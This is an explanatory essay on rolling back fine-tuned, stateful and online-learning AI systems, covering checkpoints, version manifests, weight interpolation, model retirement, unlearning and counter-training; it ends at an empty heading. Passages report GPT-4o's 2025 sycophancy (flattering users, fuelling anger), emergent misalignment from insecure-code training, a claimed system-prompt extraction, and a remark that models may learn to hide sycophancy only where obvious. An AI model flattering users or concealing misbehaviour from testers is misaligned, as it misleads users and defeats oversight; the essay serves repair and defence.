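# Why rollback is hard for fine-tuned, stateful and online-learning AI systems, and what to fall back on

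## What rollback means, and what a checkpoint leaves out

Rollback means returning a deployed system to an earlier version or condition after a fault. Operators of ordinary software do this routinely. If a new release of a website breaks the payment page, the operator restores the previous release, and the page works again while engineers look for the cause. The same approach works for some AI systems, but for many others it repairs only part of the damage, because their behaviour may also depend on training that continues during service, notes about past conversations or half-finished tasks. They may also have already changed things outside the system. Where full rollback is impractical, an operator can fall back on a safe mode, a reduced service in which something simpler and better understood replaces the faulty model.

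### The easy case

Suppose a model sorts incoming email into spam and not spam. Its weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input, don't change after training. The model keeps no record of the messages it has sorted. It runs on its owner's servers, so the owner controls every copy, and the owner still has last month's model file as well as this month's.

Software for switching between such files has existed for years. Olston, Fiedel and colleagues (2017), in *TensorFlow-Serving*, described the system with which Google ran many of its trained models. With the version numbers from the configuration guide of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, the procedure goes like this:

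1. Version 42 answers all requests and carries the label "stable".
2. Training delivers version 43. The operator loads it alongside version 42, labels it "canary" and tries it out. A canary is a trial of a new version on a small share of traffic before full release. In the cautious variant version 42 still answers everybody, and version 43 receives only copies of some requests, so the operator can compare the two sets of predictions without exposing users to the new model.
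3. If the predictions look right, the operator moves the label "stable" to version 43.
4. If a fault appears later, the operator reinstates the old configuration, in which "stable" means version 42.

When the server has already unloaded version 42, the operator must also choose whether to reload it before or after unloading the faulty version. Reloading it first avoids a gap in service but needs memory for both. Unloading the faulty version first suits very large models but briefly interrupts service.

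This works because each version is a separate file that does not change after training. Some Google models received a new version every few minutes, but Olston and colleagues noted that Google generally did not update models in place while they were serving, partly because that made debugging and quality control difficult. Cloud providers still offer much the same procedure. In Alibaba Cloud's *Manage releases, canary deployments, and version rollbacks*, a rollback restores a service's deployment configuration, which includes the software image, resource specifications, environment variables and startup command. None of these includes anything the service has gathered while running, which does not matter for the spam filter because it gathers nothing.

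### Where other systems differ

Many AI products start from a base model, a general-purpose model that can be adapted to a particular use. For example, a base language model might write a polite letter but hasn't been trained on a particular shop's returns policy. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new data or rewards, which changes its weights. The shop might fine-tune the base model on its old support conversations. Another method, which takes less compute, leaves the base model's weights frozen and trains an adapter, a small set of added weights that works only with that base model. A translation firm could keep one base model and swap in one adapter for contracts and another for recipes.

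As far as the weights go, a fine-tuned model is no harder to restore than the spam filter, provided that the owner has kept the earlier version. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026), a report on a small and fast decision model, shows how exact the restoration can be. Call the weights before training θ₀, the weights after training θ⋆, and the difference between them Δ. The developers deploy

θ(λ) = θ₀ + λΔ

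and control it with the single number λ. At λ = 1 the fully trained model is in service. At λ = 0 the old weights are back, bit for bit, and values in between weaken the training by degrees. The developers regard such a rollback as a configuration change that needs no fresh qualification. That seems right for the weights and too strong for the system around them: the equation cannot show whether the old weights still suit data that has piled up since. And if the owner has lost θ₀, or θ₀ already had the fault, there is nothing clean to return to. What remains is retraining, or counter-training, which is further training meant to cancel the effect of earlier training.

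In online learning, a model has no clear version numbers because it is updated continually from the data it receives in service, as when a music app adjusts its recommendations after every skipped song. An operator who suspects a fault can hold the model, freezing its learning while it continues to serve. The operator can also use replay, restoring a saved copy and reprocessing the events recorded after it was saved, preferably without the harmful ones.

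State is information that a system carries from one request to the next, such as memories, caches, counters or task progress. For example, a chatbot that saves a customer's shoe size in a database has state. The model hasn't learned anything in this case, because its weights stay the same.

Even a system with none of these features can suffer from drift, which is change over time in the data, or in the relation that the model has to predict. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, keep the two apart. Inputs may change while the right answers stay the same: *CaDrift* (2026) gives the example of a car recogniser that has trained only on sunny days and then meets snow, although a car is still a car. Or the right answer itself may change, as with an email offering a video call with a doctor, which once looked like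 spam and is now ordinary. Software can detect a change in the inputs without knowing the right answers. A change in the relation typically shows up only once somebody has supplied them. An operator who brings back last year's model may therefore bring back one that has become worse in the meantime, and may not find out for a while. (The reverse can happen too. Old conditions sometimes return, as the seasons do, and then the older model may fit better.)

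### The recovery boundary

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model or of running state, from which an operator can restore it. Each checkpoint has a recovery boundary, the set of components that it restores. Everything outside the boundary stays as it is. If the operator makes the checkpoint at time *c* and rolls back at the later time *r*, then

**system after rollback = restored parts (at *c*) + unrestored parts (at *r*) + outside world (at *r*)**

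where the plus sign means "together with". The formula simplifies one that Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, wrote for AI agents; in theirs an unrestored part may also restart from some older condition.

At time *c* all the parts were at *c*, and just before the rollback they were all at *r*. Both combinations had run in service. The rollback combines restored parts from *c* with everything else from *r*, which is a new combination unless the unrestored parts and the outside world happen not to have changed in between. The spam filter has almost no unrestored parts, so its rollback brings back very nearly the old system. Rolling back a system that has stored several days of memories produces a mixture that may never have existed before.

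A new mixture of states can still be acceptable. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) calls a state of a distributed system consistent if it could occur during a correct run without failures, even if it never did. Its standard example of inconsistency is a message that the receiver has on record but the restarted sender does not, which no correct run could produce. The survey also treats the outside world as something that cannot roll back, since a printer cannot take back a printed character and a cash machine cannot recover the money it has paid out. Such changes are external effects, meaning changes outside the system that restoring a checkpoint does not undo. The operator therefore has to find out whether anything outside the recovery boundary depends on something the rollback removed.

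Testing before release seldom answers this, because testers usually try one version at a time. The best evidence comes from ordinary software. *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) examined 123 upgrade failures in eight widely used systems. About two thirds arose because two versions were incompatible, and the versions interacted more often through stored data than through network messages. In one case, the old version of the cluster manager Mesos saved its checkpoints without an identifier that the new version expected, and the upgrade brought down every worker machine. Of all the upgrade bugs, 63% were found only in production. Some also damaged stored data, and rolling back does not easily repair it.

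Han, P C and colleagues (2026) report in *UpFuzz* that most data-format mismatches between versions are still discovered only after release. Their automated tester found 15 previously unknown mismatches in the latest stable versions of three storage systems, and developers have confirmed eight. They also describe an older bug in the Cassandra database that caused no crash but made a query return two rows instead of one after an upgrade.

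These figures concern upgrades, and the 2021 sample came from public bug trackers, so they cannot be used to estimate how often AI rollbacks fail. But the same mechanism applies in reverse to rollbacks, because the old version has to read what the new version wrote. The mismatch may be harder to notice with a language model, which accepts almost any text and will probably return a fluent answer, whereas a program often stops at a record it cannot parse.

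### A support assistant, from Monday to Thursday

Suppose that a shop runs a support assistant. It consists of a fine-tuned language model, a file of memories about customers, a search index of the shop's policy pages, and permission to issue small refunds. Every night a training job fine-tunes the model on the day's conversations. On Monday the assistant works well. That night the job trains on conversations in which staff had waived the 30-day return limit for parcels lost in a storm, and from Tuesday the assistant waives the limit for everybody. On Thursday staff notice and put Monday's weights back. The shop now has

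**weights (Monday) + customer memories and search index (Thursday) + issued refunds (Thursday)**

The weights are sound again, but the memory file still contains a note from Wednesday saying that a certain customer may return her boots at any time. The restored model cannot tell that a faulty model wrote the note, and may well honour it. Staff also made a legitimate change to the search index on Wednesday when they replaced the returns page, and nobody has tested Monday's model with the new page. The refunds remain paid, and the customers have emails confirming them.

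The shop could widen the recovery boundary and restore Monday's memory file as well. This would delete the false promise, but also every address and complaint that customers have supplied since Monday and the notes of which refunds the assistant has issued. A customer who writes again on Friday might then receive the same refund twice. The memory file would match the weights again, but it would no longer reflect what has happened outside the system since Monday.

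### Five things to revert

The shop also has to consider the nightly training job and any conversation that was under way when staff intervened. A training process usually consists of several programs. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its answers, some programs update the weights while others generate the answers. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these programs hold different states and may advance at different speeds, so recovery has to coordinate them. One system in the survey, WeChat-YATT, also saves the job's position in the training data. Without it, a restarted job could use some examples twice or skip others.

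How fully a running task can be rolled back depends largely on what its checkpoint saves. The coding-agent checkpoints in *RippleCP* (2026) save the working files, the transcript and the facts the agent has discovered, but not running processes or open tool sessions. On average, they take about 4 seconds to create and 10 to restore. The method in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) also saves the memory of running programs, including the browser's. However, restoring closes existing network connections, and the developers do not promise that a task will continue identically if it involves external services.

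A checkpoint can also be internally inconsistent if it captures files and processes at different moments. *Belayer* (2026) prevents this by pausing every process in the agent's container, saving the files and the process memory, and discarding the checkpoint unless both copies succeed. These systems serve training and experiments, where few outsiders are waiting for an answer, so a rollback can lose fewer connections than it would in a live service.

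The table sets out the five things that may need reverting, with the obstacle peculiar to each.

| What may need reverting | In the shop's case | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Monday's model | A clean earlier version must exist, and an adapter also needs the exact base model it trained with |
| Learning process | The nightly job and its place in the conversation logs | Its parts advance separately, and if it resumes on the same data it can train the fault back in |
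| Stored data | Customer memories and the search index | Good and bad entries have accumulated together, so restoring the old copy erases both |
| Running tasks | A refund conversation that is half finished | Saved files and transcripts do not bring back live processes, sessions or connections |
| External effects | Refunds paid and emails sent | They lie outside every checkpoint, and only a new action can correct or offset them |

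## Reverting a fine-tuned model when the earlier version still exists

An owner who has kept last week's weights can restore them exactly, but the service's behavior also depends on several other files and settings from the same version. Teams often keep these in different places and change them on different days, so a rollback can easily restore some and miss others.

### The parts of one version

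| Part | What it does | What can go wrong if it doesn't match the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Supply the general abilities | The adapter adjusts numbers it did not train with |
| Adapter | Adds the fine-tuned behaviour | The faulty training stays in service, or no fine-tuning does |
| Tokenizer | Turns text into the numbers that the model reads | The numbers stand for the wrong pieces of text |
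| Prompt template | Lays out instructions, documents and conversation as in training | The model may take a customer's words for instructions |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions before each conversation | A workaround for the fault goes on steering a model without the fault |
| Sampling settings | Control the randomness and length of answers | Answers become erratic or stop short |
| Filters | Block some inputs and outputs | Thresholds that suited the other version block too much or too little |
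| Numerical format | Sets the precision of the stored weights | Close decisions may come out differently |
| Serving software | Prepares inputs and runs the model | The same file gives different answers |

Some mismatches are obvious at once. Suppose token ID 5012 stands for "refund" in the old tokenizer and "parcel" in the new one. With the new tokenizer, the old model treats every "parcel" as "refund", and with enough such swaps its output stops making sense.

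Other rollback failures are harder to notice. *this-that-model-1.0* reports tests of a decision model on questions about mazes, with the same maze presented as a text drawing, as prose or as JSON, a common format for structured data. At first the model got 37.3% of the JSON questions right, when guessing would have got 39.4%. After further training it got 93.6%. If customers' software switches to JSON because of this improvement, and the operator later finds a fault and restores the earlier weights, the service will again do no better than guessing on these questions, even though the weights have been restored exactly. The software won't crash, because the model can only return one of the options the caller has listed, so every wrong answer looks valid.

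Restoring an older weight file doesn't help when the fault lies outside the weights. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time in ChatGPT on 10 January 2026 and by mistake also lowered the "Extended" setting, which users choose for harder questions. It restored that setting on 4 February.

Serving software can cause the same confusion. OpenAI's *Changelog* entry of 25 September 2026 describes a bug in image encoding that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images. OpenAI fixed it without changing the models' names, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. A customer who compared results from 24 and 26 September was therefore comparing different systems, even though the model name was the same.

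A rollback can easily lose sampling settings. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, does not accept custom values for temperature or top-p, the two usual controls on randomness. Customers who move to it have to delete those values from their requests. If they later return to the older model by changing only the model name, that model runs with default settings instead of their earlier values.

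The practical remedy is to give the whole set of parts one version number and save with it a list that identifies the exact copy of each part. The list can identify a file by its fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents. To roll back, the operator restores every part on an earlier list instead of only the weight file.

### Full copies or adapters

Keeping old versions takes up storage. A model with 70 billion parameters (individual weights) at 2 bytes each takes up 140 GB, so saving a full copy every week uses 7.28 TB in a year. An adapter 0.2% the size of the model takes up 0.28 GB. A year of weekly adapters plus one copy of the base model takes up about 155 GB, or 2% of the space needed for full copies.

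Adapters are also quicker to swap, because a server that already has the base model in memory only has to fetch the adapter. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, copying a 0.28 GB adapter takes about a quarter of a second, compared with just under two minutes for a 140 GB full model.

The drawback is that all 52 adapters depend on one base file and become useless if the owner loses it. If somebody replaces the base with a newer release of the same shape, an old adapter will still load without an error because its dimensions fit. But it will be adjusting different weights from those it was trained with, so the result may be slightly or badly wrong. Compressing the base can cause a similar problem. At half a byte per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model shrinks from 140 GB to 35 GB, and an adapter tested on the larger file may behave differently on the smaller one.

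Some owners merge the adapter into the base weights to make the model run faster. They should keep the original base file, because subtracting the adapter later does not reliably restore it. If a computer kept only three significant digits, adding 0.007 to a weight of 0.996 would give 1.003, which it would store as 1.00. Subtracting 0.007 would then give 0.993, not 0.996. Real number formats also round, and the error can occur in any of the model's billions of weights.

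A full copy avoids most of these dependencies, but it still needs the matching tokenizer, prompts and settings. A reasonable compromise is to keep full copies of the few versions that were in public use for a significant period and only adapters for the rest.

### Rollback as a single number

An owner who has both the starting weights θ₀ and the trained weights θ⋆ can also roll back with the interpolation formula θ(λ) = θ₀ + λ(θ⋆ − θ₀), where λ = 0 restores the starting weights and λ = 1 keeps the trained ones. Adapters can be scaled the same way. In *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026), a paper on models that control robot arms, a factor of 0 gives the frozen base model and a factor of 1 gives the fully trained one. Many adapters consist of two small matrices whose product the server adds to the base weights. The operator has to scale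 the product, because halving both matrices leaves only a quarter of the weight change.

Setting λ = 0 is a true rollback if θ₀ is the version that served customers last week. But if θ₀ is a general-purpose base model, setting λ = 0 removes everything else the owner taught the model along with the fault. The shop whose assistant had begun to waive the return limit would get an assistant that had never learned its returns policy, so it needs Monday's adapter to restore Monday's assistant.

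Setting λ between 0 and 1 looks attractive as a milder response, and several experiments support it. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested an image model after fine-tuning on 200 kinds of birds. Moving the weights halfway back to the originals raised one score on a held-out benchmark from 71.6 to 82.3, while the corresponding score on the training birds stayed at about 91. That result comes from a single training seed. *OPDArena* (2026) varied λ from 0 to 2 in language models and found that moving back towards the base can keep much of the gain on the trained task while recovering accuracy elsewhere.

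The contrary evidence comes from reward models, which score other models' answers. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), setting the factor to 0.75 partially improved performance for one model and dataset, but smaller values substantially worsened it on both the model's training data and new data. Two other combinations of model and dataset showed the same pattern more strongly. Interpolating between two working models produces a new model that may perform worse than either.

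These experiments show that partial interpolation can recover abilities that fine-tuning had eroded, but they don't show that keeping half of the fine-tuning change keeps half the fault. At λ = 0.5, the shop's assistant might waive the limit for half its customers, for all of them or for none. An operator in a hurry should therefore set λ to 0, or to an intermediate value that has already passed its tests.

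Even λ = 0 restores only the numbers to which the operator applies the formula. *Losing the name before the box* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied models that find objects in images and draw boxes around them. Before fine-tuning on a narrow set of objects, a detector called OWLv2 boxed 90.06% of the objects outside that set, by a strict standard of accuracy. Afterwards, it boxed only 37.82%. Mixing a quarter of the original model back in (λ = 0.75) improved this coverage in every combination tested and lowered accuracy on the narrow task by at most 2.47 points.

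But Bui and colleagues mixed back more than the trained weights. Some image models also store normalisation statistics, which are averages from past data used to rescale the model's internal signals. In the one detector where they separated the effects of the weights and the statistics, the repair came mainly from the statistics. A switch that covers only the trained weights would leave these statistics at their fine-tuned values. The mixing formula doesn't cover the system prompt, the filters or any stored data.

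### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

The best-documented rollback of a large language model is that of GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT at the time. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The fullest account of the rollback is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, and this time it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

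The tests before release did not detect this. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its release process. It decided to rely on the positive test results over the testers' concerns, which it later called the wrong decision.

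OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. It monitored early use over the next two days, and by Sunday the fault was clear. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

OpenAI changed the system prompt first because it is text sent with each conversation, so an operator can replace it without loading new weights. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, quoted the versions from before and after the change, which a hacker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted. The earlier version contained an instruction to "match the user's vibe", and the later one an instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

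But a new prompt could not remove what the model had learned from its rewards. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman that an instruction against sycophancy might only teach a model to avoid it where it would be obvious. OpenAI still had the previous version, so it could restore that instead of training the fault away.

If Pliny's extraction was accurate, OpenAI restored the old weights with a prompt it had revised while the faulty model was running. That combination would have been new, though apparently harmless. In its account, OpenAI also mentions no change to the conversations and memories that users had built up during those days.

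In a smaller case in June 2025, OpenAI rolled back a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. In the earlier GPT-4o case, OpenAI had no such monitoring for the behaviour that went wrong, and relied on user feedback and its own judgement of early use.

A rollback can take a day, even though restoring a file takes minutes, because most of the time goes into moving a large service without interrupting it. OpenAI has not described its servers in this account, so the following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a company runs a model on 1,000 servers and switches 100 at a time. Each batch takes an hour to finish its current conversations, load the old weights, pass a few checks and take on traffic again while engineers watch for errors. The whole rollback then takes ten hours.

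Rolling back 1,000 servers in hourly batches of 100 takes ten hours. During the first hour 900 servers still run the faulty version, during the second 800, and during the tenth none. That adds up to 4,500 server-hours of faulty service after the decision to roll back, the same as running the whole fleet on the faulty version for four and a half hours. Switching 500 servers at a time would take only two hours, but it would remove half the capacity, which few services can spare in the daytime. While both versions are running, two users may also get different answers to the same question. It is therefore sensible to patch the prompt on the first night, while waiting for the rollback to finish.

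### What a customer of a hosted model cannot restore

OpenAI could revert to an earlier version because it had its own model files. Many companies instead rent a model through an API, which lets their software send requests to the provider's servers. They never hold the weights, so they can revert only to versions the provider still offers.

Even finding out which version is running can be difficult. Some model names are aliases, which the provider can point at a different model. OpenAI changed the model behind the alias "chat-latest" four times between 24 June and 24 November 2026. It announced each change in its *Changelog* and recommends other models for production, but the changes do not appear in the customer's own code or settings. A customer who resends a September request in December will not get the September model. A name that includes a date, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, is safer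 because it refers to one release for as long as the provider runs it.

The earlier version may not remain available for long. In the API terms it published in November 2026, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks, and OpenAI can shorten any of these periods over safety or compliance concerns. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave only three months' notice that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will shut down on 14 January 2027. In some cases, a customer can pay for dedicated capacity to keep a model running beyond its shutdown date.

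Fine-tuned models also depend on the provider's decisions about when to retire models. OpenAI shuts them down along with their base model, however well they work. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, sets a separate schedule for fine-tuned versions, so the same kind of model may last longer with one provider than with the other.

When OpenAI retired older base models in early 2024, it told customers to fine-tune replacements on newer ones. It is now withdrawing that option in stages. It stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on 7 May 2026. On 2 July it excluded organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 even active customers cannot start new jobs. A company with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will lose the ability to train a successor at OpenAI eight days before it loses the model.

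In the discussion thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer asked whether the money spent on a tuned GPT-4.1 mini had been wasted. In an earlier thread, *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026), a reply from April 2026 confirmed that fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano were due for removal on 23 October. The recommended substitute was GPT-5 nano, which customers could not fine-tune. OpenAI has since scheduled GPT-5 nano for shutdown on 11 December, seven weeks after the removal date for the fine-tuned models.

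A vendor can also retire a model from one product and keep it in another. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and its coding tool Codex but left API access unchanged, according to the copy of its announcement in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. Codex users who sign in with a subscription have therefore lost GPT-5.5, but those who use an API key can still go back to it, a difference Business Today pointed out in *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex*. In November the general GPT-5.5 model was not on OpenAI's list of upcoming API shutdowns.

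When OpenAI removed GPT-5.4 from Codex at the end of August, it told customers to update workspace defaults, saved settings, managed configurations, custom agents and scheduled tasks. Anybody who wants to return to an earlier model has to check the same places, since one forgotten scheduled task will keep calling the wrong model.

A customer can preserve everything around the model: the prompts, the training examples, and a set of test questions with good answers. It is best to keep these in-house, because OpenAI has announced that its service for storing reusable prompts and its evaluation tools will both shut down on 30 November 2026. The customer can use this material to adapt another model and check whether it is good enough. Such a migration takes far longer than a rollback, so it is best to start preparing when the provider announces the model's shutdown. Once OpenAI sets a shutdown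 date for a model, its API includes the date in the model's information, and a short program can check for it every day.

### When users want the old version back

Users and the operator may disagree about which version is safe and worth having. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT but soon had to bring it back. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying users had said they needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to the new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

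OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1% of daily users still chose it, according to company figures that Tech Digest reported. That is probably more than a hundred thousand people, given ChatGPT's size.

People may have protested because they had built habits and projects around a particular model and the company took it away without warning. VentureBeat reported a harsher view from one critic, who saw the campaign to save GPT-4o as evidence of the problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. Both explanations may be true, for different users. The events of April give the second some support. OpenAI found then that training on users' ratings had helped make the model sycophantic, and that the people who tried it before release had liked it.

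Users can be satisfied with a faulty version, so their complaints after a rollback do not prove that the rollback was wrong. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August, it was replacing an old product and could leave the model available for another six months. An operator has to remove a seriously faulty version at once, and explain why to users who have grown fond of it.

### Why nobody can recall open weights

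A developer can also publish a model's weights for anybody to download, as OpenAI did in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It designed these models for teams that want to run and customise models on their own infrastructure or with a hosting company. This solves the problem of retirement for those teams, because their adapters will work for as long as they keep the exact base file and software that can run it.

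A developer that releases a model's weights gives up the ability to roll it back for everyone. When OpenAI reverted GPT-4o, it changed the model on servers it controlled, so every ChatGPT user got the earlier version whether they wanted it or not. Copies of an open-weight model are on other people's machines, and the developer usually doesn't know where they all are and has no technical means of replacing them. It can take down the download page, but anyone with a copy can pass it on. Changing the licence may deter law-abiding companies, but it doesn't remove existing copies. Other people may also have fine-tuned the model and published the results under new names, with the original fault still present. The most the developer can do is publish a corrected version, explain what was wrong with the old one and ask everybody to switch.

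## Removing the effect of training when no clean version is available

Some operators have no earlier version to restore. They may have overwritten it, or the fault may already be present in the oldest copy they kept. Others do have a clean copy but would lose weeks of useful training by going back to it. Suppose the shop with the support assistant saves each night's adapter over the previous one. By Thursday Monday's weights are gone. The shop would like to remove Monday night's training, which taught the assistant to waive the return limit, and keep what it learned on the next two nights about a new range of shoes. (Those nights are not entirely clean either. The assistant was already waiving the limit in Tuesday's and Wednesday's conversations, and the nightly job trained on them too.)

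An owner who has lost only the base model may be able to get it back. In *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) recovered base weights from several adapter-tuned versions of the same model. This does not help the shop, which needs a clean fine-tuned version.

### Why subtracting a training step fails

Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0, and each round of training moves the weight halfway to a target. Faulty data with the target 10 moves it from 0 to 5. Good data with the target 4 then moves it from 5 to 4.5. When the operator discovers the faulty data, they see in the training log that the faulty round added 5, so they subtract 5 and get −0.5. But training on the good data alone would have moved the weight from 0 to 2.

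The subtraction fails because the effect of the good data depended on where the faulty data had left the weight. This happens even with an accurate log and no rounding. The good data pulled the weight down by 0.5 from 5, but would have pushed it up by 2 from 0. Subtracting 5 removes the faulty data's change but leaves the correction to it, so the weight ends at −0.5 instead of 2.

The right amount to subtract is 2.5, because the later round halved the earlier round's contribution. This is easy to work out for one weight and a simple rule, but a real model has billions of weights, each of which affects how the others change. Usually the only sure way to find the right values is to retrain the model without the faulty data.

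Subtraction does work for the most recent round, where it is the same as rolling back one step. If the good data had come first, the weight would have gone from 0 to 2 and then to 6, and subtracting the last change of +4 would give exactly 2.

An operator who needs to remove an older step has several methods to choose from:

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | The starting weights, all the good data, and the time and money to train again | No influence from the faulty data, if the operator has found all of it |
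| Subtracting a weight difference | The weights from before and after the faulty step, or an estimate of the difference | An exact result only if no training followed |
| Retraining from partial checkpoints (SISA) | Data split in advance, with a separate model for each part | The same as full retraining, at lower cost |
| Approximate unlearning | Usually the faulty data | In general, nothing beyond what tests show |
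| Counter-training | Examples of good behaviour | Nothing beyond what tests show |

### Subtraction with a scaling factor

Task arithmetic treats the change a training run makes to a model's weights as something an operator can add or subtract. An operator who did not keep the weights from before and after the faulty run can estimate this change by training a copy of the base model on the faulty data alone. The operator then subtracts the change from the current model's weights, usually after scaling it by a factor chosen through testing.

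In the example with one weight, a factor of 0.5 gives the right answer, since 4.5 − 0.5 × 5 = 2. But the operator can tell that 2 is right only if they already know the answer or have tests good enough to identify it. In a large model, different weights also need different corrections, which a single factor cannot provide. Task arithmetic takes little enough compute to be worth trying, but like the partial interpolation described earlier, it produces a new, untested model.

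### Retraining only a part

SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021, avoids the problem by preparing for removal before training starts. The owner divides the data into separate parts, or shards, and trains one model on each. Within a shard, the owner adds the data slice by slice and saves a checkpoint before each new slice. In use, the system combines the predictions of all the models, for example by majority vote.

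Suppose there are ten shards of ten slices each, and a bad record turns up in slice 7 of one shard. The owner restores that shard's model from the checkpoint saved before slice 7, deletes the record and retrains on slices 7 to 10. If every slice takes equally long, this repeats 4% of the original training. It removes the record's influence completely, because the other nine models were never trained on it.

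The saving disappears if the bad records are spread evenly, since the owner then has to roll back all ten models. An owner who expects whole batches to go wrong, such as one night's conversations, should keep each batch within one shard. With SISA, the owner also has to run ten models instead of one, and each will probably be less accurate because it learns from only a tenth of the data. Voting works much better for a spam filter, which chooses between two labels, than for a support assistant, which writes paragraphs. The owner also has to split the data before training, so cannot adopt SISA after discovering a fault.

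### Approximate unlearning

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen data from a trained model. The usual standard is retrain equivalence, which means the repaired model should make practically the same predictions as one trained from scratch without that data. Full retraining meets this standard by definition. Approximate methods aim to come close with much less compute, and many of them use only the data to be forgotten. The simplest is gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training update to make the unwanted answers less likely.

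Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, showed that the result depends on the order of the original training. The single weight illustrates why. Let each round of unlearning push it away from the target 10 by half the distance between them:

| | Faulty data came first | Faulty data came last | Distance apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 4.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
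| After one round | 1.75 | 4 | 2.25 |
| After two rounds | −2.375 | 1 | 3.375 |

Both models have seen the same data and should end at 2, but they move further apart with every round. One is close to 2 after a single round, while the other passes 2 during the second round. An operator who did not already know the right answer would not know when to stop.

Yu and colleagues proved a general version of this for linear regression models with more parameters than data points. After enough steps of gradient ascent, the average squared difference between the two models' predictions satisfies

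d ≥ C(1 + ρ)²ᵗ

where t is the number of steps, and C and ρ are positive constants that depend on the data and on how far apart the models were at the start. In the example ρ is 0.5, so the squared distance grows by a factor of 2.25 each round. It follows that after enough steps the two models cannot both match the retrained one.

The proof does not cover large language models, so Yu and colleagues ran experiments. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on the same four datasets in four different orders, then tried to make each model unlearn one of them, a set of safety refusals. Gradient ascent lowered the smallest Llama model's log-probability of the refusals by 7.9 when they had come first in training, but by only 0.18 when they had come last. In the largest Qwen model, refusals learned last were more likely after unlearning than before. The loss of accuracy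 on mathematics problems also differed by more than 20% between orders.

Recently learned data was generally the slowest to unlearn. This is a problem for operators because they often notice a fault soon after the training that caused it. An ordinary rollback would have been easiest at that point if they had kept the previous checkpoint.

### Counter-training

The impossibility result does not apply to methods that also use good data. Counter-training is one such method, and it requires the least from the operator, who needs neither the old weights nor the faulty data. The shop could write a few hundred conversations in which the assistant politely enforces the 30-day limit, and train the assistant on them.

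Much of the evidence on whether counter-training works comes from research on emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can start to behave badly in general. They trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user. The model also gave dangerous medical advice and praised Nazis in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Emergent misalignment is a demanding test for counter-training because the bad behaviour extends far beyond the data that caused it.

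The most hopeful result comes from OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers to a set of general questions were still misaligned, which amounted to a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to code, left 0.5% misaligned. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) interprets emergent misalignment as an erosion of the model's earlier safety training, which would help explain why so little good data can realign the model.

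When Wang and colleagues tested a wider range of bad behaviours, light fine-tuning made all of them less frequent, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Unrelated good examples had mostly suppressed the general misbehaviour but done less to reduce the insecure coding that started it.

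### Misbehaviour that ordinary tests miss

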